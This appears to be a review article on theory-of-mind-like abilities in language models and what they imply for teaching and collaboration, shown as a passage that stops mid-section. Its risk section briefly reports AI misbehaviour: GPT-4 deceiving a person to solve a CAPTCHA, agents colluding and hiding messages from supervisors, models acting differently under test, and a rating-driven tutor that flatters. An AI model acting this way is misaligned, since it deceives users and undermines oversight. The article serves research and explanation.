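# How theory-of-mind-like abilities in language models could help or hinder teaching, collaboration and communication

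## Theory of mind and how language models are tested for it

Theory of mind (ToM) is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, goals and feelings to others and to use them to explain, predict or influence what they do. People rely on it when they teach, work together or talk. For example, a teacher guesses what a pupil has misunderstood, and a colleague leaves out what everyone already knows. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do something similar when they tutor students, help with a job or mediate a dispute. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2023 about how well the models do this and what the usual tests measure.

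The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff's (1978) study of apes, *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, which applied it to any creature that attributes mental states, such as purposes or beliefs, to itself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them yields predictions about behaviour. They showed an adult chimpanzee, Sarah, videotapes of a human actor struggling with problems, and concluded that she could attribute mental states to people. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk offer a simpler explanation for such feats. A chimpanzee that has often seen pursed lips and bristling hair followed by a charge can group them as a threat display and get out of the way, with no notion of anger. There is now much the same doubt about whether language models attribute mental states.

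The standard theory-of-mind test for children dates from the 1980s and checks whether they understand that someone can hold a false belief. In its best-known form, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. The child is asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. Her belief has to be false, since otherwise a child could answer correctly just by saying where the marble is. Children start to pass this test at about four. In a related test, a bag labeled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and the child has to say what a newcomer will expect to find inside.

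### Four abilities under one name

Discussions of theory of mind often treat four abilities as one, and Sally's story calls for only the first. Suppose a pupil adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5. First, a system could read a story about her and predict her next answer. Second, in a live exchange with a real pupil, it could work out from her mistakes that she adds the tops and the bottoms separately. Third, it could act on that inference, as a good tutor might by asking her for 1/2 plus 1/2, where her method gives 2/4 and she can see that something has gone wrong. The fourth ability is sharing her frustration, which is empathy, or emotional perspective-taking. The encyclopedia article *Theory of mind* contrasts this with the cognitive kind. A tutor can diagnose and correct the error without empathy, and tests of theory of mind do not measure whether a language model feels anything.

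Even within a short story, a model can correctly report what a character knows but fail to use that knowledge to predict what the character will do. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three models on SimpleToM, a set of short scenarios with matched questions about what a character knows, what the character will do, and how to judge that behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 99.4% of the knowledge questions correctly but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions. Each question offered two answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The model mostly predicted that people would act on information it had said they lacked. Adding a reminder of the character's mental state to the prompt raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, so much of the failure lay in not using what the model could already report. Worked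 examples raised the behaviour score to 66.0%, but the judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

### Watching and taking part

Sally's story and SimpleToM are both spectator tests, in which the model reads about other people and answers questions about their mental states without affecting what they think. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, object to relying on such tests. A model can predict where Sally will look for her marble by using a rule of thumb such as "people look for things where they last saw them", without attributing any belief to her. People also mostly use theory of mind on someone they are dealing with, who can respond.

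Moore and colleagues distinguish two kinds of understanding that a spectator test cannot separate. Associative understanding is a learned mapping from cues to behaviour, such as that characters who were out of the room when an object was moved will go to its old place. Causal understanding treats beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, so that whoever changes a belief can expect a different action. Planning theory of mind applies causal understanding in an interaction, by finding out another person's mental states and then choosing actions that change them as intended. For example, someone who wants to persuade a friend to adopt a vegan diet does well to learn whether the friend cares about animals, the climate or cooking time before choosing an argument. Associations may be enough when all the relevant facts about the friend are given, but they help less in deciding what to ask.

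Some evidence supports the distinction. OpenAI's o3 model did well at persuading a programmed target when told what the target knew and wanted, but did no better than chance when it had to find this out. Moore and colleagues concede that such behaviour does not identify the mechanism. Weak multi-step planning or poor tracking of information could produce the same failure.

### How a language model learns

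Developers first train a neural network on a very large amount of text to predict the next word. Novels, news and arguments are full of people with desires, suspicions and mistaken beliefs, so a network must track mental states to some extent to predict such text well. The training text also contains the Sally-Anne story many times, so a correct answer to it is weak evidence that a model can reason about beliefs. Developers then fine-tune the network on examples of instructions and good responses.

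The next stage is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare the model's answers, a second network typically learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the model to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely. The model therefore learns to maximise ratings, which record what people thought of an answer when they read it. Whether the answer helped them later doesn't affect training unless somebody measures it. More recently, developers have added rewards for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. This produces reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

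### The record on stories

In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, Kosinski (2024) gave eleven models 40 newly written false-belief tasks. Each task consisted of a false-belief story, three near-copies in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model earned credit for a task only if it got all eight right. In one control, Sam opens a mislabelled bag and looks inside before reading the label. A model that still predicts she will believe the label is following a template. The oldest models solved none of the tasks. Two models from November 2022 and March 2023 solved 20%, and the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds.

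Those controls were added later. Kosinski's February 2023 preprint did not include them, and the best-known reply to it appeared within weeks. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed a detail or two in stories that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. When the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" was made of transparent plastic, the model still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had packed the popcorn and written the false label herself. In another story, John leaves a cat *on* a basket, Mark moves it onto a box, and John comes home and looks around the room. GPT-3.5 gave a 97% probability that John thought the cat was on the basket.

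Ullman argues by analogy that such failures should not be averaged away. A machine that gets a hundred multiplications like 5 × 5 right and then fails on 213 × 261 has probably memorised a table, and a score of 99% would hide that. The argument is sound, but it does not identify what the models lacked. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container story in small steps and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. This failure reflects a gap in common sense about transparent materials and eyesight as much as a gap in reasoning about minds.

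Two studies from 2024 compared GPT-4 with adults. Strachan and colleagues gave it tasks from earlier psychological work and found that it matched people on false belief and did better than them on irony, but its training data probably included those tasks, as the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, avoided this problem by using seven new, unpublished stories. They tested higher-order reasoning, where the order is the number of mental states nested in a sentence, so "I think you believe that she knows" is third-order. GPT-4's overall score did not differ significantly from that of adults in Britain, who gave more than 29,000 responses. The abstract states that GPT-4 beat adults at the sixth order, where it scored 92.9% and they scored 82.1%, but the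 paper's statistical test found no significant difference there. The only order with a significant difference was the fifth, where adults scored higher.

By January 2026, the plain Sally-Anne story no longer distinguished between good models. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, report full marks for GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek's R1, including on a version about what one character believes another believes. Because Ullman's altered stories were already public, they wrote new ones on the same principles. The models answered most of these correctly, and Claude did better with reasoning switched on. But nearly every model still failed when containers were see-through or objects lay on top of things. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu returns. Claude's summary of its reasoning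 labels this "a classic false belief task" and concludes that Adu will go to the chest, though the flower is in plain view. The scores are rough because each kind of change had only two questions, but the error is the one Ullman described three years earlier.

### Tests in which the model plays a part

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) turned the Sally-Anne test into a planning problem. The model receives a goal, such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room, and has to achieve it by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. The intended belief can be true or false. Across 600 tasks, GPT-5, a model from August 2025, succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. The humans' results varied less from one setting to the next.

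Each task also had a matching spectator test in question-and-answer form. Of 440 false-belief tasks, GPT-5 solved 74 by acting while failing the matching questions, and answered the questions correctly but failed to solve the task on another 62. For this model, failing the questions was a poor guide to failing the task. The experiment covers only half of planning theory of mind, because the characters went wherever the model sent them and believed whatever they saw, so the model never had to find out what anyone thought.

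*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models in competitive games. In one, the model played an "employee" who chooses whether to work or shirk while an "employer" decides whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to the player's expectations over 150 rounds. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points, and 27.8 when the prompt made it predict the employer's move before choosing its own. The same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average from 14.2 to 22.4 even though most of its predictions were wrong, so a model can score higher in a social game without understanding the other player better. In rock-paper-scissors against three opponents of increasing sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted the depth of its reasoning to each and outperformed the human players.

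Cooperation makes different demands. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, published in July 2026, built a game around Schelling points, the options on which people converge without communicating because they stand out to everyone. Two copies of a model each receive a profession, say tailor and surgeon, and the same four words: bicycle, scalpel, fabric, stitches. They win if they pick the same word. What they should pick depends on who knows what:

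| What the players know | Expected choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It is the word both trades share |
| The tailor knows about the surgeon, but the surgeon does not know about the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of cloth, and the tailor can allow for that |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It is the only word that favours no trade |

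Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the two conditions where at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither knew, it struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models did far worse, matching on the expected word in roughly 20 to 30% of games when only one player knew the other's profession. Typically, that player didn't account for what its partner didn't know, and chose its own trade's word or the shared one. A tutor that did the same would explain things in terms the pupil hasn't learned yet.

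The gap between models is probably real, but its size is hard to trust. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the scenarios, including the word lists, which may have favoured it. Nearly all its rivals were open models of at most 31 billion parameters, so the comparison provides little evidence of how other leading models would perform. Each model played only against itself, over ten scenarios. Rocca and colleagues have no human results yet, so nobody knows how many real tailors and surgeons would settle on "bicycle".

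### Why "ToM-like"

These results support a cautious label, "ToM-like ability", for behaviour by a language model that would count as theory of mind in a person. The label does not imply anything about how the model produces the behaviour or whether it feels anything. Kosinski already used the term, and argued that machines behaving "as if" they had theory of mind would matter even to readers who deny that machines have it. The label also does not imply that the ability holds up under small changes, or that a model with higher test scores will serve its users better.

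There is now some direct evidence of how models produce the behaviour. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied the attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, as it read false-belief stories. Attention heads are small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. To find out what each head contributed, the researchers copied its output from one story into another and checked whether the model's answer changed. Heads in the middle layers registered whether a character's belief still matched the world, and a largely separate set in later layers retrieved the answer.

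The middle-layer heads were not specific to minds. Mostly the same heads responded when the outdated record was a photograph taken before an object moved, or a computer program's copy of a list that had since changed. Signals taken from the photograph stories shifted the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than signals taken from belief stories did. In people, by contrast, a region on the right side of the brain responds substantially more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs.

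Sahin and colleagues used only three story templates, and they leave open whether the model also has machinery specific to beliefs. A general mechanism for detecting out-of-date records is enough to predict where Sally will look for her marble. Their experiment did not test how a model handles wants, moods or motives, which, unlike beliefs, have no obvious counterpart in a photograph.

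## Why the same ability is expected to help and to harm

The hoped-for benefits and feared harms of ToM-like ability mostly involve the same inferences. Knowing what a person believes, wants or feels makes it easier both to help and to mislead them. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) gives an early list of predicted benefits and harms, based on what psychologists have found about theory of mind in people and what would follow if language models had something similar. One of its recommendations is to find out whether models already adapt their answers to a user's apparent state of mind.

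### Five hopes and their counterparts

People often don't explain clearly what they want from software. "Help me file my tax return" could mean that the user wants to find a tax adviser, complete the form, or learn how filing works. A model that could tell which one the user meant would save them a lot of explaining, but it could also guess wrong. Street imagines an assistant that mistakes a user's complaints about their boss for a wish to resign, when the user only wanted to ask about a new project. The user can correct a wrong guess about the tax return with one more message, but could lose their job if the assistant sends an unwanted resignation email, so misreadings matter more once assistants can act on their own. Even a correct guess is not always a reason to help, since the user may want to hurt someone.

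A model that estimates what a listener knows can also tailor its explanations, leaving out the familiar parts and explaining the rest at the right level. It can use the same estimate to work out which falsehood the listener won't notice. Street cites a case in which GPT-4 persuaded a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps bots off websites, by posing as a person with a visual impairment. Tailoring explanations can also lead to unequal treatment if people who seem less knowledgeable get worse answers. A model that can predict how someone will feel about an answer may favour answers that please them in the moment. For example, a voter may want to pick the best candidate for the community but prefer answers that don't challenge their political bias.

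In people, theory of mind supports cognitive empathy, or understanding how someone feels. Street expects this ability to make chatbots more useful in education, psychological support and care for the elderly. But a chatbot that responds to users' feelings may lead them to disclose too much, rely on it emotionally and spend less time with other people. It may also encourage them to see a mind in the chatbot, because thinking "it knows I'm sad" already attributes a thought to it. That belief can help users predict what the chatbot will do, but it is harmful if they expect the chatbot to behave like a person.

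In a group, a model could advise a co-author to soften a comment, or find the right moment to raise a difficult point in a negotiation. Children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops, which is some reason for optimism. But Street cites studies in which ringleader bullies had better theory of mind than their followers and victims. In negotiation simulations by de Weerd and colleagues, software agents that reasoned about more levels of nested mental states outscored agents that reasoned about fewer. An assistant with that ability would help its owner and put anyone with a worse assistant or none at a disadvantage.

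Street also discusses moral judgement. A model that considers intentions might advise a user not to resent a friend who forgot to send an invitation. But people are more likely to call an act intentional when they disapprove of its outcome, and a model with the same bias could assign blame unfairly.

Greater accuracy would reduce only some of these risks. The resignation email results from a wrong inference, so better inference makes it less likely. But Street points out that better inference also makes deception and unfair bargaining easier. A higher score on a theory-of-mind test is therefore a reason to worry less about misread goals and more about manipulation.

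Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, divides the risks into those to users and those between AI agents. The risks to users, which largely overlap with Street's, include deception, misplaced trust in a humanlike system, and loss of privacy. A scammer could, for instance, use a model to extract someone's beliefs and habits from innocuous conversation. The risks between agents include exploitation (one agent coaxes another into giving up data or control), escalation of conflicts, and collusion (agents hide messages from their human supervisors). A model that can reason about its evaluators may also behave differently when tested.

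Much of the survey's evidence shows that models can behave in these ways, but not that ToM-like ability is the cause. For example, Nguyen cites simulated war games in which language models escalated conflicts unpredictably, sometimes to nuclear exchanges. Better theory of mind might make such agents more effective opponents, as the survey suggests, but it might also prevent wars that begin when one side misreads the other.

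### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. A pupil writes 1/3 + 1/4 = 2/7. The tutor thinks the pupil may have the misconception that you add fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, or may know the method and have made a slip. Knowing only that the answer is wrong, the tutor gives the misconception a probability of 0.3 and the slip 0.7.

The answer itself is informative. A pupil with the misconception would write 2/7 with probability 0.9. A pupil who slipped could have written many other wrong answers, and would write this one with probability 0.05. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

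P(misconception | 2/7) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.305 ≈ 0.89.

The tutor can now ask the pupil to check again, show a counterexample or offer praise. One counterexample is that 2/7 is smaller than 1/3, so the pupil's method makes the total shrink when a quarter is added. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the pupil can be expected to learn from each reply and how highly the pupil would rate it. In each pair of figures, the first applies if the pupil has the misconception and the second if the error was a slip.

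| Reply | Learning (misconception, slip) | Expected learning before seeing 2/7 | Expected learning after | Rating (misconception, slip) | Expected rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Check again" | 0.05, 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.08 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Counterexample | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Praise | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.78 |

Each expected value is an average weighted by the two probabilities. After the tutor sees the answer, the expected learning from the counterexample is 0.89 × 0.5 + 0.11 × 0.1, or about 0.45. Before the tutor sees the answer, "check again" is very slightly better. Afterwards, the counterexample's expected learning is more than five times as high as that of "check again", because checking does little for a pupil who will apply the same wrong method again.

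A system that maximises ratings makes the same inference (0.89) but chooses praise, which teaches the pupil nothing. It would have chosen praise even before seeing the answer, because praise already had the highest expected rating (0.66). The inference only makes the system more confident that the pupil will like the praise, since a pupil who believes in the method likes to hear that the answer is good. So in this example a system needs the inference to help the pupil, but the goal of maximising ratings leads to harm even without it.

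### Accuracy, use and objective

The pupil benefits only if the tutor's inference is accurate, the tutor uses it, and the tutor's objective is the pupil's learning. Any of these conditions can fail.

Some errors of inference reduce learning more than others. If the tutor mistakes a misconception for a slip, expected learning falls from 0.5 to 0.05. If it mistakes a slip for a misconception, expected learning falls only from 0.3 to 0.1. So the counterexample is the better reply when the probability of a misconception is above about 0.31, even if a slip is more likely.

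Real pupils seldom give evidence as clear as 2/7. *Inferring what the student knows in one-to-one tutoring* analysed 44 sessions in which graduate students tutored undergraduates in research methods. Students' replies to questions such as "Do you understand?" were very misleading, and the quality of their answers was the most reliable guide to what they understood. A human or AI tutor that relies on asking pupils whether they understand will often misjudge what they know.

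Language models also tend to fill gaps in that picture by making things up. *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) tested five models on 30 requests for advice, such as how to start training for a marathon, paired with profiles of ten invented people. When the models had no information about the person, at most 1% of their answers contained fabrications. When they had a few facts, the rate rose to between 3.7% and 11.7%, and the models mentioned fewer of the relevant facts they were missing. Partial knowledge seems to have made them behave as if they knew the person well.

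To reduce fabrication, Litvak and Liu arranged the facts about each person under six headings, such as health, personal history and feelings, and marked anything missing as unknown. Fabrication fell to between 1.7% and 4.0%, and the models asked more questions. Their first answers scored about 0.2 points lower for usefulness on a five-point scale, partly because the models asked questions before advising. The people were invented and another language model did the grading, so the exact rates may not carry over to real users.

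*Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes a related precaution for systems that learn about someone over many conversations. They would keep several explanations of the person's behaviour open and revise them as evidence comes in, instead of inferring a fixed trait from one pattern. The fractions tutor does this by still giving a probability of 0.11 to the explanation that the pupil made a slip. It can raise that probability if the pupil gets the next few sums right.

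An accurate inference helps only if the system uses it. In the earlier results, Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified what characters knew but mispredicted what they would do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), the source of those stories, reports the same problem in much larger models. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside and walks to the supermarket cashier. In results added after the paper first appeared, GPT-5 correctly answered 98.5% of questions about what such characters knew, but only 64.4% about what they would do next and 40.0% about whether their behaviour was reasonable. Guessing would give 50%.

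Telling models to think step by step did not reliably help. Even with that instruction, GPT-4o predicted that a neighbour would avoid a toolbox because there was a venomous snake in it, which the neighbour had no way of knowing. Reminding models what the character knew often worked better. It had also helped Llama, and it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on predicting behaviour from 67.0% to 96.9%. The size of the gap between identifying mental states and applying them also depends on the test. Saxena and colleagues tried three models on OpenToM, a different set of stories, and found a gap of at most 8.5 percentage points. On a third set, one model did better at applying mental states than at identifying them.

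Newer models still often fail to use what they can infer about the person giving them instructions. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined real conversations between programmers and coding agents and judged about 47% of the instructions incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. The agents recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. In a typical mismatch, a user sees an error about a missing package and asks the agent to reinstall it. Reinstalling doesn't fix the error, because the package is already there and the program is running in the wrong environment.

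Ruan and colleagues then built 390 test cases around mistaken beliefs of this kind, in programming, education, culture and personal preferences. When they only asked GPT-5.6 Sol to help, its solutions averaged 24.4 out of 100. When they told it to infer the user's beliefs and background and apply them, the average rose to 37.5. Telling it to reason step by step produced an average of only 26.0, so extra reasoning does not explain most of the gain. However, every case contained a mistaken belief, so the instruction to consider the user's beliefs may have helped partly by hinting at the problem, and real users do not tell the model when they hold a mistaken belief.

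More conversation also helped in the education cases, where GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 39.8 with no earlier turns to 61.8 with ten. That fits the fractions example, where a single answer raised the probability of a misconception from 0.3 to 0.89.

A system can make accurate inferences about a user and use them well while serving an objective that doesn't benefit the user. Ordinary training on human ratings can produce such an objective without the developer intending it. Others may choose one deliberately. Street mentions advertisers and political campaigns, which could use a model's inferences to make people want to buy something or vote a certain way.

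Nguyen suggests research on ways to remove the dangerous part of the ability and keep the rest, including unlearning, which tries to delete selected knowledge or skills from a trained model. In the fractions example, however, the tutor that teaches and the system that flatters use the same estimate of the pupil, so there is no separate harmful inference to delete. Deleting the estimate would return the tutor to saying "check again" without stopping the flatterer from praising. Unlearning may be more useful where a harmful use needs information that the helpful one does not, such as a pupil's family income.

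### Doubts about whether theory of mind matters

Some researchers think people attribute too much social behaviour to theory of mind. In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (2025), van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn point out that an observer cannot tell whether a person who opens a door for a colleague has thought about what the colleague wants or simply always opens doors. People rely on habits and scripts for much of their social life, and think hard about other minds mainly when something unexpected happens.

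Software can also do well without reasoning about what others think. Van der Meulen and colleagues cite a statistical model, trained on records of people playing the negotiation game Coloured Trails, that performed about as well as an agent with explicit theory of mind. They also cite Maia, a chess program trained on human games. It correctly predicts a player's next move about half the time in positions with several sensible options, without representing what the player thinks.

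The fractions tutor could also work this way. A programmer could write a rule that shows the counterexample whenever a pupil's answer equals the sum of the numerators over the sum of the denominators. For 1/3 + 1/4 = 2/7, the rule gives the same reply as the Bayesian calculation. The rule fails, and inference about the pupil is more useful, when a pupil makes an error that nobody anticipated or when two misconceptions lead to the same answer and the tutor has to find a question that separates them.

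It is also uncertain whether good diagnosis is why tutoring works. *Why students learn more from dialogue* recounts a 2001 suggestion by Chi and colleagues that students may benefit mainly because a tutor gives them many chances to ask, answer and work things out. The figures in the fractions example rest on the opposite assumption, since they make the counterexample much better than "check again" for a pupil with the misconception. If any reply that gets the pupil thinking works about as well, diagnosing the pupil accurately adds little.

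Harm may also require less theory of mind than people fear. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that giving models personal information about the people they were trying to persuade, or training them to use it, increased persuasion by only 0.43 percentage points on average. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. The experiments do not settle how much theory of mind could add, because the models were given information such as a person's starting opinion and did not have to discover what would change it.

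In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Gurney argues that researchers have spent too little time studying when theory of mind is worth using. Simulated machines that switch between a few states by fixed rules can evolve to cooperate and fight without anything like theory of mind. In people, too, what looks like mind-reading can have a simpler cause. In one experiment, people responded faster when a figure on the screen shared their view of some dots, but an arrow in place of the figure had the same effect.

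ASIST, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, built AI coaches for search-and-rescue teams. The coaches made useful contributions, but their theory-of-mind-like abilities were largely redundant because teams could excel at the tasks without much social interaction. Reasoning about other minds can even make results worse. Gurney interprets the negotiation simulations by de Weerd and colleagues as showing that higher-order reasoning helps in unpredictable settings but can be a handicap in simple ones, where it uses up computation and may stop at the wrong level of reasoning.

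Gurney proposes a model of when theory of mind is worth the effort. The conditions include a difference in what the parties know, since otherwise there is nothing to infer, as well as how complex the situation is and whether someone could calculate a solution directly. Gurney designed the model for conflicts and has not yet validated it, but its conditions suggest that tutoring is a promising use. By definition, a pupil and a tutor know different things, and nobody can calculate the best explanation without some idea of what the pupil has misunderstood.

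When Ruan and colleagues gave models a correct description of the user's belief and background, the models' solutions generally improved, but average scores fell for every model tested when the description came from another user. The content of the description therefore mattered in these cases, and a general reminder to think about the user would not have been enough. The researchers built every case around a mistaken belief, so the result does not show how often ordinary requests depend on one. Their sample of real programming conversations suggests that such requests are common in programming. Among the cases where instructions fell short of what the task needed, 89.4% contained direct or strong evidence linking the problem to the user's state of mind, such as what the user had seen or assumed.

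## Choosing what to teach a learner: a controlled experiment

What is worth teaching depends on what the learner already knows. *Teaching as a natural cognitive ability* (Strauss, 2005) defines teaching as acting on one's beliefs about what a learner knows, with the intention of increasing that knowledge. On this definition, teaching requires theory of mind, because the teacher has to notice a gap in someone else's knowledge and intend to close it. As a contrast, Strauss cites Premack's observation that a mother cheetah gives no extra time to a cub that is slow in learning to kill prey.

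It is hard to tell from ordinary tutoring whether a language model teaches in this way, since a good explanation may come from a picture of the pupil or from a habit of explaining things well. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, therefore gave models a puzzle in which reasoning about the learner and following a rule of thumb often lead to different lessons. ("Mentalizing" is another word for using theory of mind.)

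### Teaching as reasoning about a learner

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, put the idea into mathematics. The teacher knows the right hypothesis h, such as a rule, and picks data d, such as an example, to bring the learner to believe it:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The right-hand side is how strongly the learner would believe h after seeing the example. The exponent α sets how strictly the teacher keeps to the best examples. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random among the true examples. A learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help can infer more from each example, so the best way to teach depends on how the learner learns, and vice versa. Solving the model means finding a teaching strategy and a learning strategy that fit each other.

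The researchers tested this with a game in which a teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points as inside or outside it to help a learner guess where it is. Two points in opposite corners are the most helpful, because a learner who expects help will draw the tightest rectangle around them. Eighteen students played the teacher. After an adjustment for area, 87% of the points they marked inside the rectangle were in the corners, and 97% of those outside were close to its edge. Learners assumed the points marked corners when they believed a teacher had chosen them, but not when they had picked the points themselves. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 151 people designed necklaces to teach a set of recurring motifs. The designs were simpler than expected by chance, which is consistent with teachers preferring examples that have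 few other interpretations.

In the rectangle game, all learners start with the same knowledge. Real teachers also have to consider what a particular learner would gain. Stanford (2019) reported that a team led by the psychologist Hyowon Gweon had found that children aged five to seven did this, choosing to teach things that would be rewarding for the learner and hard to work out alone. Gweon's review, *Inferential social learning* (2021), treats teaching and learning from others as the same kind of inference, guided by an intuitive understanding of how people think, plan and act.

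However, children start teaching before they can pass the usual tests of theory of mind. *Teaching, naturally* (Strauss, Calero and Sigman, 2014) reports that children of three and a half teach one another games, mostly by demonstration, though they do badly on false-belief tasks. Some children adjust their help to the learner's progress at four or five, and by seven children do this well. Strauss and his co-authors take this as a sign that the child keeps updating a picture of the learner. But the rule they describe is to help less after a success and more after a failure, which anyone can follow by looking only at the last result.

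Theory of mind seems to be associated with more elaborate teaching. In *The influence of children's theory of mind and sibling relationship quality*, a study of Chinese families with two children, the teaching child's theory-of-mind score accounted for 48% of the variation in how much that child used cognitive strategies in a maths and spatial task. This is a correlation, and a third factor such as verbal ability could explain both.

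Biologists often define teaching by its effect, as behaviour that helps a naive individual learn and leaves the teacher somewhat worse off, so meerkats and some ants count as teachers. Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023), in *The cultural evolution of teaching*, argue that mindreading is only one component of human teaching, alongside spotting errors, tracking progress and resisting the urge to take over, and that its importance varies between cultures. Lomas, Psychogiou and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching*, object that the traditional account fails to separate what teaching is for from how teachers do it, and leaves out simple rules of thumb. If they are right, teaching well is not in itself evidence of theory of mind in people or language models.

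### The graph task

In the task used by Harootonian and colleagues, a learner moves from the top of a network of circles to the bottom and collects the points in each circle it visits. The learner is a simple program that knows only some of the connections between circles and takes the best route it knows. The teacher sees the whole network, the points and one route the learner took, and may reveal a single connection. The learner then plans its route again.

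The ideal or "Bayes-optimal" teacher begins with inverse planning, which means reasoning backwards from the route to the knowledge that would have made it the best choice. It then works out how much each connection x would help, averaged over everything the learner might know:

U(x) = Σ P(T | route) × [V(T with x added) − V(T)]

The sum is over every set T of connections the learner might know. P(T | route) is the probability of T given the route, and V is the number of points on the best route that T allows.

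The real graphs had 17 connections, but this invented example has only four. From the start, S, the learner can go to A (2 points), B (5) or C (0), and from C on to D (9). The learner went to A. It cannot have known about S→B, because B is worth more. It also cannot have known both S→C and C→D, because together they lead to 9 points. It may have known only S→C, only C→D, or neither. If every set of connections is treated as equally likely beforehand (a flat prior), each of these three possibilities has a probability of 1/3.

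| Connection revealed | Gain if the learner knows neither S→C nor C→D | Gain if it knows only S→C | Gain if it knows only C→D | Expected gain | Points at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S→B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| S→C | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2.33 | 0 |
| C→D | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2.33 | 9 |

The Bayes-optimal teacher reveals S→B. The study's main rule of thumb, the reward heuristic, adds the points at the two ends of each connection and reveals the connection with the highest total. Here that is C→D, which is useless two times out of three because the learner doesn't know how to get to C. The study's Teaching Score is the expected gain from the chosen connection divided by the largest gain available, so the heuristic scores 2.33/3, or 0.78.

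The result depends on what the teacher infers from the learner's route. Suppose a teacher knows only that the learner must have known S→A, and treats all eight sets of connections that include it as equally likely. In some of those sets, the learner already knows S→B. The expected gain is then 1.125 from teaching S→B and 1.375 from teaching either of the other two connections, so this teacher would wrongly choose one of those two.

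On some graphs, both strategies can lead to the same choice. If B were worth 3 points instead of 5, revealing S→B would gain only 1 point, and the heuristic's choice of C→D would tie for best. A teacher who chose C→D could then be using either strategy.

To find out which method a teacher uses, the researchers compared its choices over many graphs with the predictions of several candidate strategies. These included the Bayes-optimal teacher, weaker versions that skip inverse planning, rules based on reward or on position in the graph, and methods that solve the graph as a puzzle without considering a learner. Real teachers are not perfectly consistent, so each strategy's scores have to become probabilities:

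P(x) = exp(βU(x)) / Σ exp(βU(x′))

Here x′ runs over all the connections the teacher could reveal, and a higher β means more consistent choices. In the small graph, a Bayes-optimal teacher reveals S→B 48% of the time when β = 1 and 93% of the time when β = 5.

The researchers fitted β, or the equivalent weights, to each teacher and compared the strategies by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

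BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

L is the probability the fitted strategy assigns to the teacher's actual choices, n is the number of choices and k is the number of adjustable parameters. A lower BIC is better. With 40 choices, each extra parameter adds about 3.7, so a more flexible strategy has to predict noticeably better to get a lower BIC. BIC can only rank the strategies being compared, and the teacher's real strategy may not be among them.

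### How people and models taught

Some of the same researchers had already given the task to people in *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* (2025). Some participants taught as if they were working out what the learner knew, and others as if they were following a low-effort rule, so their Teaching Scores formed two clusters.
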